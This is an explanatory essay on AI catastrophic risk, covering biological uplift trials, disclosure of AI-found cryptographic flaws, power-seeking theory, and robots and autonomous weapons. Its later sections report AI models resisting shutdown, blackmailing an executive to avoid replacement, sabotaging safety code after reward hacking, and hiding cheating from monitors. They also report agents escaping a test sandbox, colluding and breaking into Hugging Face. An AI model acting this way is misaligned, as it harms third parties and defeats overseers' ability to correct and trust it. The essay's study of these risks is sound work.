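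AI did seem to help with parts of the work. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, but the 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

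The wide range is the trial's main weakness. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter if millions of people had access.

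In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. A real attacker would have none of these advantages and would want to avoid detection. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and would now have much better models.

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The organiser also warns that the trial covers only one kind of threat, a beginner who wants to do basic laboratory work. Nobody has run a comparable trial with teams of experts working on something new, which would be much harder to organise and run responsibly. This gap is serious because experts can tell when a model is wrong and would be the first people able to use a new design.

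Later trials have not filled this gap. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the developer Reflection asked beginners to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, with no laboratory work. Those who used its new model, Beam, scored lower than those who used an existing model, Kimi K3. This is some evidence that releasing Beam would add little danger, but it can't show that the overall danger from AI is small, because both groups had AI. If every developer compares its new model only with the best one already available, the total uplift could grow a great deal even though each release appears to add little.

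It is hard to say how much a given uplift would matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what would follow if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. They thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would then be twice as high. The increase is less than fivefold, presumably because lack of skill is only one of the things that now prevent outbreaks.

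### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A cook can follow a recipe exactly and still ruin the sauce, because the recipe doesn't show what "thick enough" looks like. If making a weapon depends on such skill, an AI model that produces text can't supply it, and the world is safer than we would guess from the test scores.

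History gives this objection some support. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years, but as far as anyone knows its attempted biological attacks killed nobody. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even state programmes struggled when they had written instructions but not the people who had developed the method. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot trial with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It too holds that an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge.

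The Cambridge trial supports this idea less than it first seems to. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, which would make sense if they needed to see how to do things. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that many people had used the wrong materials in one of the core tasks. That task began with choosing materials and a method, which could be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, but the other 44 did not all fail at the bench. Many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 people had used the right materials with the right method.

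The success rate among people who started correctly was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. If all 60 people who requested materials had started correctly and then done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But the models' bad advice seems to explain a good part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This makes the trial less reassuring, since developers can correct bad advice much more easily than they can improve someone's manual skill.

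But 17 of the 29 people who started correctly still failed, so skill mattered as well. Researchers disagree about how long that skill would take to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different abilities. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has described before. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. But about 95% of both groups failed to finish the core tasks, even though they worked in a laboratory where somebody else had already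 bought everything.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further, concluding that models can already guide a motivated person through developing a biological weapon. Its evidence is the guidance that models gave. The trial is better evidence about beginners because it measured what people managed to do with such guidance, but its models are now more than a year old. No published trial of this size has tested current models in a laboratory.

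Robots might eventually make the skill unnecessary. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where a person types a request and AI agents plan the experiment and run the equipment, so the user needs much less skill than before. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed it when it broke, and it has worked only with DNA and related molecules, never with living animals. For now, the staff still need the skill, and they can at least ask what an experiment is for.

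### What to publish

In December 2026 researchers had to make a real decision about an information hazard, though in cryptography rather than biology. Cryptography protects bank payments, medical records and private messages with mathematical problems meant to be too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics, but nobody had publicly reported them.

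The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which governments had adopted because future quantum computers might break the old ones. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

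Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The difference is sensible, because publishing the flaws of a scheme nobody depends on helps researchers without helping criminals.

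Keeping the details secret removes only part of the hazard. Anyone who reads the December announcement learns that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them, which is a good reason to start looking. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed and named the two older families of cryptography that people should assume are affected, which narrows the search further. But companies won't rush to replace their cryptography without knowing why, so a useful warning could hardly have avoided revealing this much. Waiting was also risky. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new cryptography can't protect messages that have already been copied.

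The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports this kind of careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography has become strong because people constantly try to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. (The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which is good evidence for her view because a third could probably do the same.

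Still, a delay can help even if it doesn't prevent anything. If slower research had kept attackers from finding the weaknesses until 2028, most of the internet might have moved to the new standards by then. Goldwasser would presumably reply that few people would have hurried to switch without the discovery, which is probably right in this case.

The argument is weaker in biology. People can't replace their immune systems the way a company can replace a broken cipher with a better one that already exists, and researchers who find a way to make a virus more dangerous may have no remedy to release alongside it. Someone can therefore reasonably welcome attacks on cryptography and still think that some experiments with viruses should not take place at all.

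### Vaccines and screening

AI can also help people stop an attack, for example by helping to design vaccines and drugs or by spotting an unusual disease in hospital records. But this help may not arrive soon enough. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Regulators in the United States authorised it eleven months later. Almost all of that time went on trials and manufacturing, so even an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. Vaccines will arrive much faster only if AI also speeds up those stages, or if people prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance.

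It is better to stop an attack than to treat its victims. Many companies that make DNA to order check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some of the screening software failed to recognise them. The team told the companies before publishing, helped them improve the software and restricted access to the most sensitive details. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team's approach was close to the best way to handle an information hazard, because a fix was ready before the public learned of the weakness. But screening protects people only if every supplier does it, since an attacker needs just one that doesn't.

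Developers can also train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block the answers. METR advises companies to build these safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good filters take months to develop. But the filters don't work on models that anyone can download and modify, and the best of those are only some months behind the leading models.

Other defences don't depend on guessing what an attacker will make. Clean indoor air and good masks work against a new virus as well as an old one, and a laboratory that reads all the genetic material in sewage can detect something spreading before doctors have identified it. These measures are slow and expensive to install, but governments can discuss them openly because a published ventilation plan would help an attacker very little.

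## Why might a machine use its knowledge against people?

Somebody has to follow the recipe for a virus before it can do harm, but an AI agent can act on what it knows, so it could do harm that no person had planned or wanted. This wouldn't require malice. Wiener's missile computer would destroy its own country only because the rules of its war games differed from what the country wanted. Researchers use the word "misalignment" for such a gap between what an AI pursues and what its makers or users intended. Here, an AI "pursues" a result if its actions reliably push towards that result and it tries another way when one way is blocked. A chess program pursues checkmate in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

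### The argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known version of the argument in a 2021 report. Some of his six premises concern whether people will build powerful agents at all. Companies have since built fairly capable ones, so most of the dispute is now about four claims:

1. Training may give an AI agent goals that nobody intended.
2. Whatever its goal, an agent is usually more likely to reach it if it stays in operation and gains money, computing power and access to other systems.
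3. Some agents will pursue these things even when doing so seriously harms people.
4. An agent that knows enough can succeed even if people try to stop it.

If all four are true, people could permanently lose control of their future to a machine whose goal is trivial.

The first claim is plausible because developers do not write an agent's goals into it. They reward it for behaving well in training and hope it learns the goal they intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two ways this has gone wrong. In one case, the reward was wrong. Researchers rewarded a simple agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In the other, an agent learned to open chests with keys, as its trainers wanted, but also to collect keys for their own sake. In a game with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

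Staying in operation and gaining money are examples of instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with many other goals. Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot whose owner has told it to fetch coffee. If fetching coffee is its only goal, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

Knowledge matters most to the fourth claim, because a robot can't guard its off switch if it doesn't know where the switch is. In 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography. If an agent found such a weakness and nobody noticed, it could enter systems whose owners thought they were secure.

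### A theorem about shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of the second claim mathematically. In a simple example of their main idea, an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, permanent shutdown. The other keeps the agent running and lets it choose one of three outcomes, such as painting a fence, mowing a lawn or sorting books.

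We don't know what the agent values, so suppose that the value of each of the four outcomes is an independent draw from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the best of the four. Shutdown is therefore best one time in four, and the agent does better by avoiding it three times in four. If n outcomes lie behind the second door, the chance that avoiding shutdown is best is

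n ÷ (n + 1),

so with 99 outcomes it is 99%.

The theorem doesn't need random draws. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest value falls on shutdown in six of these, and the agent does best by staying in operation in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that a similar majority exists in much more complicated worlds. Roughly, if the options on one side include a matching copy of everything on the other side, plus extra options, most ways of rearranging any set of values favour the side with more options.

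"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by averaging the best result it could reach from its current position for each goal. If the values of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has only one outcome and gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can still choose between two outcomes gets about 0.67, and one that can choose among three gets 0.75. Keeping options open therefore counts as seeking power, even if the agent's only goal is to sort books.

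The most familiar example is the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost is on the left, going left ends the game and leaves the player with one final screen, while going elsewhere keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most ways of scoring the game, including ones that look nothing like the real score, therefore favour staying alive. For the same reason, an agent could avoid shutdown without anything like a fear of death.

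The original theorem covers only agents that make the best possible choices in a small world they can fully observe. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to many agents that choose less well, including some that learn from experience. Neither result proves that such an agent would hurt anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that it would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from others.

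### Training is not a lottery

However, developers don't choose an agent's goals at random. In the example with two doors, a developer who wants an obedient agent is trying to produce one of the six arrangements in which shutdown comes first. We can use the theorem to count the arrangements of each kind, but not to predict how often the developer will succeed. Turner and colleagues accept this, but add that it may be hard to specify a goal that gives the agent no bad incentive.

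Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár replied to the objection in 2023. Developers can test an agent in only some situations, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in all of them, so the developers can't tell which of these goals the agent has learned. Krakovna and Kramár therefore counted only the goals that fit the training, and concluded that an agent with one of them is "likely to take actions that avoid shutdown in a new situation" (quoted in *The Veto Variable*, 2026). This is an improvement, but their argument still assumes that none of the remaining goals is much more likely than the others. An agent that has shut down without resisting in a thousand different situations will probably do so in the next one too, unless that situation is very unusual.

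In a cleverer objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a set of nine rooms that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. This makes twelve outcomes, nine of them in Dreamland, so an agent with random values would choose Dreamland three times in four. If this reasoning is right, developers can make their agents harmless by adding rooms. If it is wrong, because any sensible agent would regard the nine rooms as much the same, then counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what agents will do, even when shutdown is a single outcome.

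It seems wrong to read "three times in four" as a forecast, but the coffee robot example doesn't depend on counting. The robot has a reason to stay in operation because its particular task requires it, as do most tasks that people would pay an agent to do.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow worked out how a perfectly rational agent would tend to act if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. He found no general tendency to gather resources or improve itself, and concluded that these leanings support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. Thorstad, following Gallow, adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. That probably depends on how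 much the agent needs people. It would lose a great deal by harming them if it needed them to run the power stations, but might lose very little if it could do without them.

Thorstad's most important objection is to the third claim, that agents will pursue power at people's expense. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent that wants power might hold back for similar reasons. The argument therefore works only if agents care very little about what happens to people. A slight misalignment, such as valuing green tea too highly, wouldn't be enough.

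Thorstad doubts that large language models will turn out so badly, because they have learned a lot about human morality from text. Russell once imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs quickly. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that the model can recognise the plan as wrong, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a difficult task, as OpenAI discovered the month after Thorstad's paper appeared.

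### LeCun on drives

Yann LeCun thinks people who make this argument confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate others because they evolved in social groups where dominance helped them survive and reproduce. Machines did not evolve that way, so they would have no such drive unless somebody built it in.

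This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to want to rule because clever people often do, but it doesn't answer Turner and colleagues. Their agent has no drive to dominate and avoids shutdown only as a means to another goal. When Russell made this point in an online debate that year, LeCun replied that people clever enough to build the machine wouldn't be foolish enough to give it such a simple goal without safeguards. So his disagreement is with the first claim, because he expects developers to notice and correct bad goals.

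*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares LeCun's reasoning on a podcast with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people will be able to recover from failures. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and countermeasures to develop alongside it, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to software that must run for a century without a bug.

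Nobody can test those forecasts yet, but researchers can test whether developers are keeping unwanted goals out of today's models.

### Lessons from chimpanzees

In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous sentence, 16 signs long, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange.

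*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that research on "scheming" AI has made similar mistakes. The team criticizes its striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that credits models with intentions nobody has established. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, then let it discover that it could do so by disabling a safeguard. A model that disables the safeguard shows that it can misbehave, but it also does roughly what it was told. The team wants better experiments because it takes the danger seriously.

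Their criticism applies to some well-known results more than others. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that they would be shut down partway through. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even when Palisade had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they reported that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. The model had apparently been trying to finish its work rather than to preserve itself. Clearer instructions fixed this, which is somewhat reassuring, but the danger from the coffee robot also came from its trying to finish a task.

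Anthropic's tests of models facing replacement had better controls. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. No model blackmailed anyone when it didn't face replacement and its goal didn't conflict with the company's plans.

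So the pressure caused the blackmail. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, and the well-timed discovery of an affair in the inbox strongly hinted that they should use it. Some runs suggest that the models were not simply playing a role. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. One might expect the opposite if it had been playing a role. The experiment shows that leading models of 2025 would sometimes harm a person to avoid replacement, but the rates provide almost no evidence of how often this would happen in a real office.

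### How bad habits spread

Other experiments offer evidence about where unwanted goals come from. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which someone asked for coding help and received code with security holes, without any warning about them. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

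Betley and colleagues also trained one model on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it for a computer security class. Neither model went bad in this way. The faulty code was therefore not enough by itself, and the original model seems to have gone bad because its examples showed an assistant harming someone who trusted it. This result holds up well against the criticism from Summerfield and colleagues, because it has sensible control conditions and doesn't depend on guessing the model's motives. However, the model's bad behavior was mostly limited to what it wrote, and somebody had to train it badly first.

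Ordinary training can sometimes do this by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, as the agent with the bucket did. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to programming scores. When it was asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

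The researchers reduced the problem by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still cheated, but most of the other misconduct did not follow. Apparently a model learns something more general about breaking rules only when it cheats without permission. This supports the claim that training can instil goals nobody intended. It also gives LeCun some support, since the developers noticed the problem and found a partial fix.

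A partial fix for cheating may not be enough when many agents work at once. If 1% of the 10,000 agents on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had cheated, that would have been 100 agents. Most cheating is harmless outside the task, but one agent's trick can spread to all the others if the agents find a way to communicate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over a weekend in July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people to use. The system gained access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials. When the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), it had found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models and data on its site, and it did not yet know whose system was responsible.

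Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Its staff had first tried leading commercial models, but the safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff used a freely downloadable model instead.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. The company had been testing how well the models could break into software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got out of it and searched for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

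The company's full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), followed on 26 August. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks did most of the damage. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and took control of part of OpenAI's research network.

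Many agents already had the required answer but had read that the test would also check how they got it, so they spent days breaking into another company. Most of this cheating did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Newspapers wrote that the agents had gone rogue, but Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), adding that it had done so by cheating. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents rebelled. But the modern argument doesn't depend on a machine rebelling, and neither did Wiener's example of the monkey's paw.

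The incident closely fits the first claim of that argument. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve the tasks, but they pursued a passing mark. When the company examined the training of the main model involved, it found that the model had begun to look for hidden files and probe the system's limits more often, and that training had then reinforced this behavior. The model had also shared information with other agents without permission more often.

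Some agents also showed evidence of instrumental goals. They stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This happened on real systems, without a researcher writing a story to provoke it, so the objection that such behaviour appears only in contrived tests largely does not apply. However, it was a single incident, and the agents seem to have sought access in order to pass a test, with no sign of a wider plan.

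The agents' statements about right and wrong are harder to interpret. One described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", then mentioned the goal and carried on. Another paused because it thought the next step would do real harm, but went ahead when a fellow agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO". These agents could explain what was wrong with their plan about as well as GPT-4o could when Thorstad asked about tumours, but they continued anyway. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part. One called the break-in "clearly unethical", and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Thorstad is therefore partly right that moral knowledge restrains these models, but it restrained only some of them, and the group needed only a few willing members.

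The fourth claim, that a knowledgeable agent can succeed against resistance, has less support. The agents did defeat controls that experts designed to contain them, using previously unknown flaws. They also restored their message board after OpenAI's security team unknowingly wiped it. But nobody was watching closely: one OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May, and the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not understand what it meant. Once staff at the two companies realised what was happening, they stopped it, and neither company describes any agent trying to prevent its own shutdown.

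Better precautions might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT and found that the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its usual monitoring, which was not running during the original test, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its products are safer than its experiments, but its explanation is believable because it had deliberately removed safeguards to see what the models could do.

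OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two of the people responsible for correcting bad goals are therefore not confident that they can keep up, although LeCun may be right that developers will correct such goals as they appear.

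Much depends on whether people can keep reading agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors would have worked in July because the agents wrote their plans, and even their doubts, in fairly plain English. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer, but the model mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. In another experiment, models whose written reasoning was monitored for cheating learned not to mention cheating in it.

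## Could robots give AI the physical means to harm people?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody, because they could reach only computers. To kill people on a large scale, an AI would also need a way to act in the physical world. It might direct robots or weapons, tamper with equipment that computers already control, or get people to act for it. RAND, an American research organisation, has explored a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems.

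The physical means an AI would need depend on how many people it would have to kill. Killing half of humanity would be the worst event in history, but about four billion people would survive, roughly the world's population in the mid-1970s. For humanity to go extinct, those people would have to die too, including the ones on remote islands.

### Robots as they are

The first known death from a robot in the United States was in 1979, when an arm that fetched parts at a car plant struck a worker. The robot kept working, and nobody found the victim for half an hour. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 such deaths in national records over 26 years. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam or looking for a fault. Robots cause a tiny share of workplace deaths in the United States, which exceed 5,000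 in a typical year.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) counts 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports made to the US safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mainly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

Most of the robots in Layne's cases seem to have been traditional industrial machines, which repeat a programmed movement whether or not somebody is in the way. The number of deaths stayed almost level over the 26 years, even though the number of robots installed in factories worldwide rose from about 50,000 a year to about 400,000. The comparison is rough because the deaths are only from the United States, but it suggests that fences and power switches work fairly well. They work partly because the typical factory robot cannot leave its cage.

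Humanoid robots can move around well, but they can't yet do much useful physical work. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung suggests laundry as a better test. A running track is predictable, but a shirt changes shape whenever someone picks it up, and one sleeve may be hidden under a towel. No robot can yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket to ironing. A robot that learns to fold also can't simply pass the skill on to another robot, because the second may have different hands, joints and cameras.

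Tests of AI models that direct robots have found similar weaknesses. In 2025 the company Andon Labs had leading models steer a robot vacuum cleaner through the steps of fetching butter for someone in an office. In its report, *Butter-Bench*, the best model averaged 40%, compared with 95% for people steering the same robot. One model turned round so many times that it lost track of its position. In a contest later that year on 50 simulated household chores, the winning system earned about 26% of the available points. AI models have improved quickly in the year or so since these tests, but Fung's assessment dates from October 2026. Researchers have also talked the AI models in some robots into following dangerous instructions, so the models' refusals are not a dependable safeguard.

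There are still few humanoid robots. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, up 347% on a year earlier. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* gives another research firm's count of more than 38,000 for the year so far, and attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and other public venues. An AI that took over all of them would control slightly more robots than the New York police have officers, and most of the robots would need to recharge within a few hours.

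### Weapons that choose their own targets

A weapon needs much less skill than a household robot. It only has to find something that looks like a target and reach it, and it can break when it gets there.

The United Nations defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Some warships have had guns that can do this to incoming missiles since about 1980. Weapons that search for people and vehicles on their own are newer, and their use is harder to confirm. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not say whether those drones had killed anyone.

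The war in Ukraine has produced better evidence. The drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a trial near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier, in which drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area and then chose their own targets. According to a Ukrainian summary, *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), people later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. The account comes from a developer of such technology, which the summary says is not in wide use.

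On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the remains of this drone and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) gives this account, citing The New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software.

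Ukraine is not a neutral source, but software found in the wreckage is stronger evidence than a developer's recollection. The three people died when the drone crashed on its way to something else, which doesn't show that the drone chose to kill them. The danger is more like that of the factory robots than that of a machine that plans to harm people.

Autonomous weapons could still kill on a scale that earlier small weapons could not, because one person can launch many of them without finding a pilot for each. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. If every one had killed one person, which is far more than drones achieve in practice, about one in every 1,800 people alive would have died, a massacre but nowhere near extinction.

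Governments have discussed limits on AI weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2026, the chair of one of the convention's committees proposed that states negotiate a draft treaty by 2028. Shortly afterwards, on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

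The convention works by consensus, however, so a few states can stop the rest. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that when the members met in Geneva in November, opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented formal treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions only Russia as blocking the negotiations. The members instead told a group of experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss hosts called this a significant step forward, but the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

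A binding treaty would restrain the governments that signed it, but not an AI that took control of their weapons. It could still reduce the number of weapons that work without a person, leaving fewer for an AI to take over.

### RAND's three scenarios

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

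Vermeer's team first considered nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, or an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions or break into the systems that control the weapons. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that even launching all the world's warheads would probably leave survivors. There are a little over 12,000 warheads, or about one for every 680,000 people. They could not poison all the world's farmland with radiation, and even if they fell where the most fuel would burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

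RAND's finding is compatible with billions of deaths. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly by famine. That would still leave about three billion people alive.

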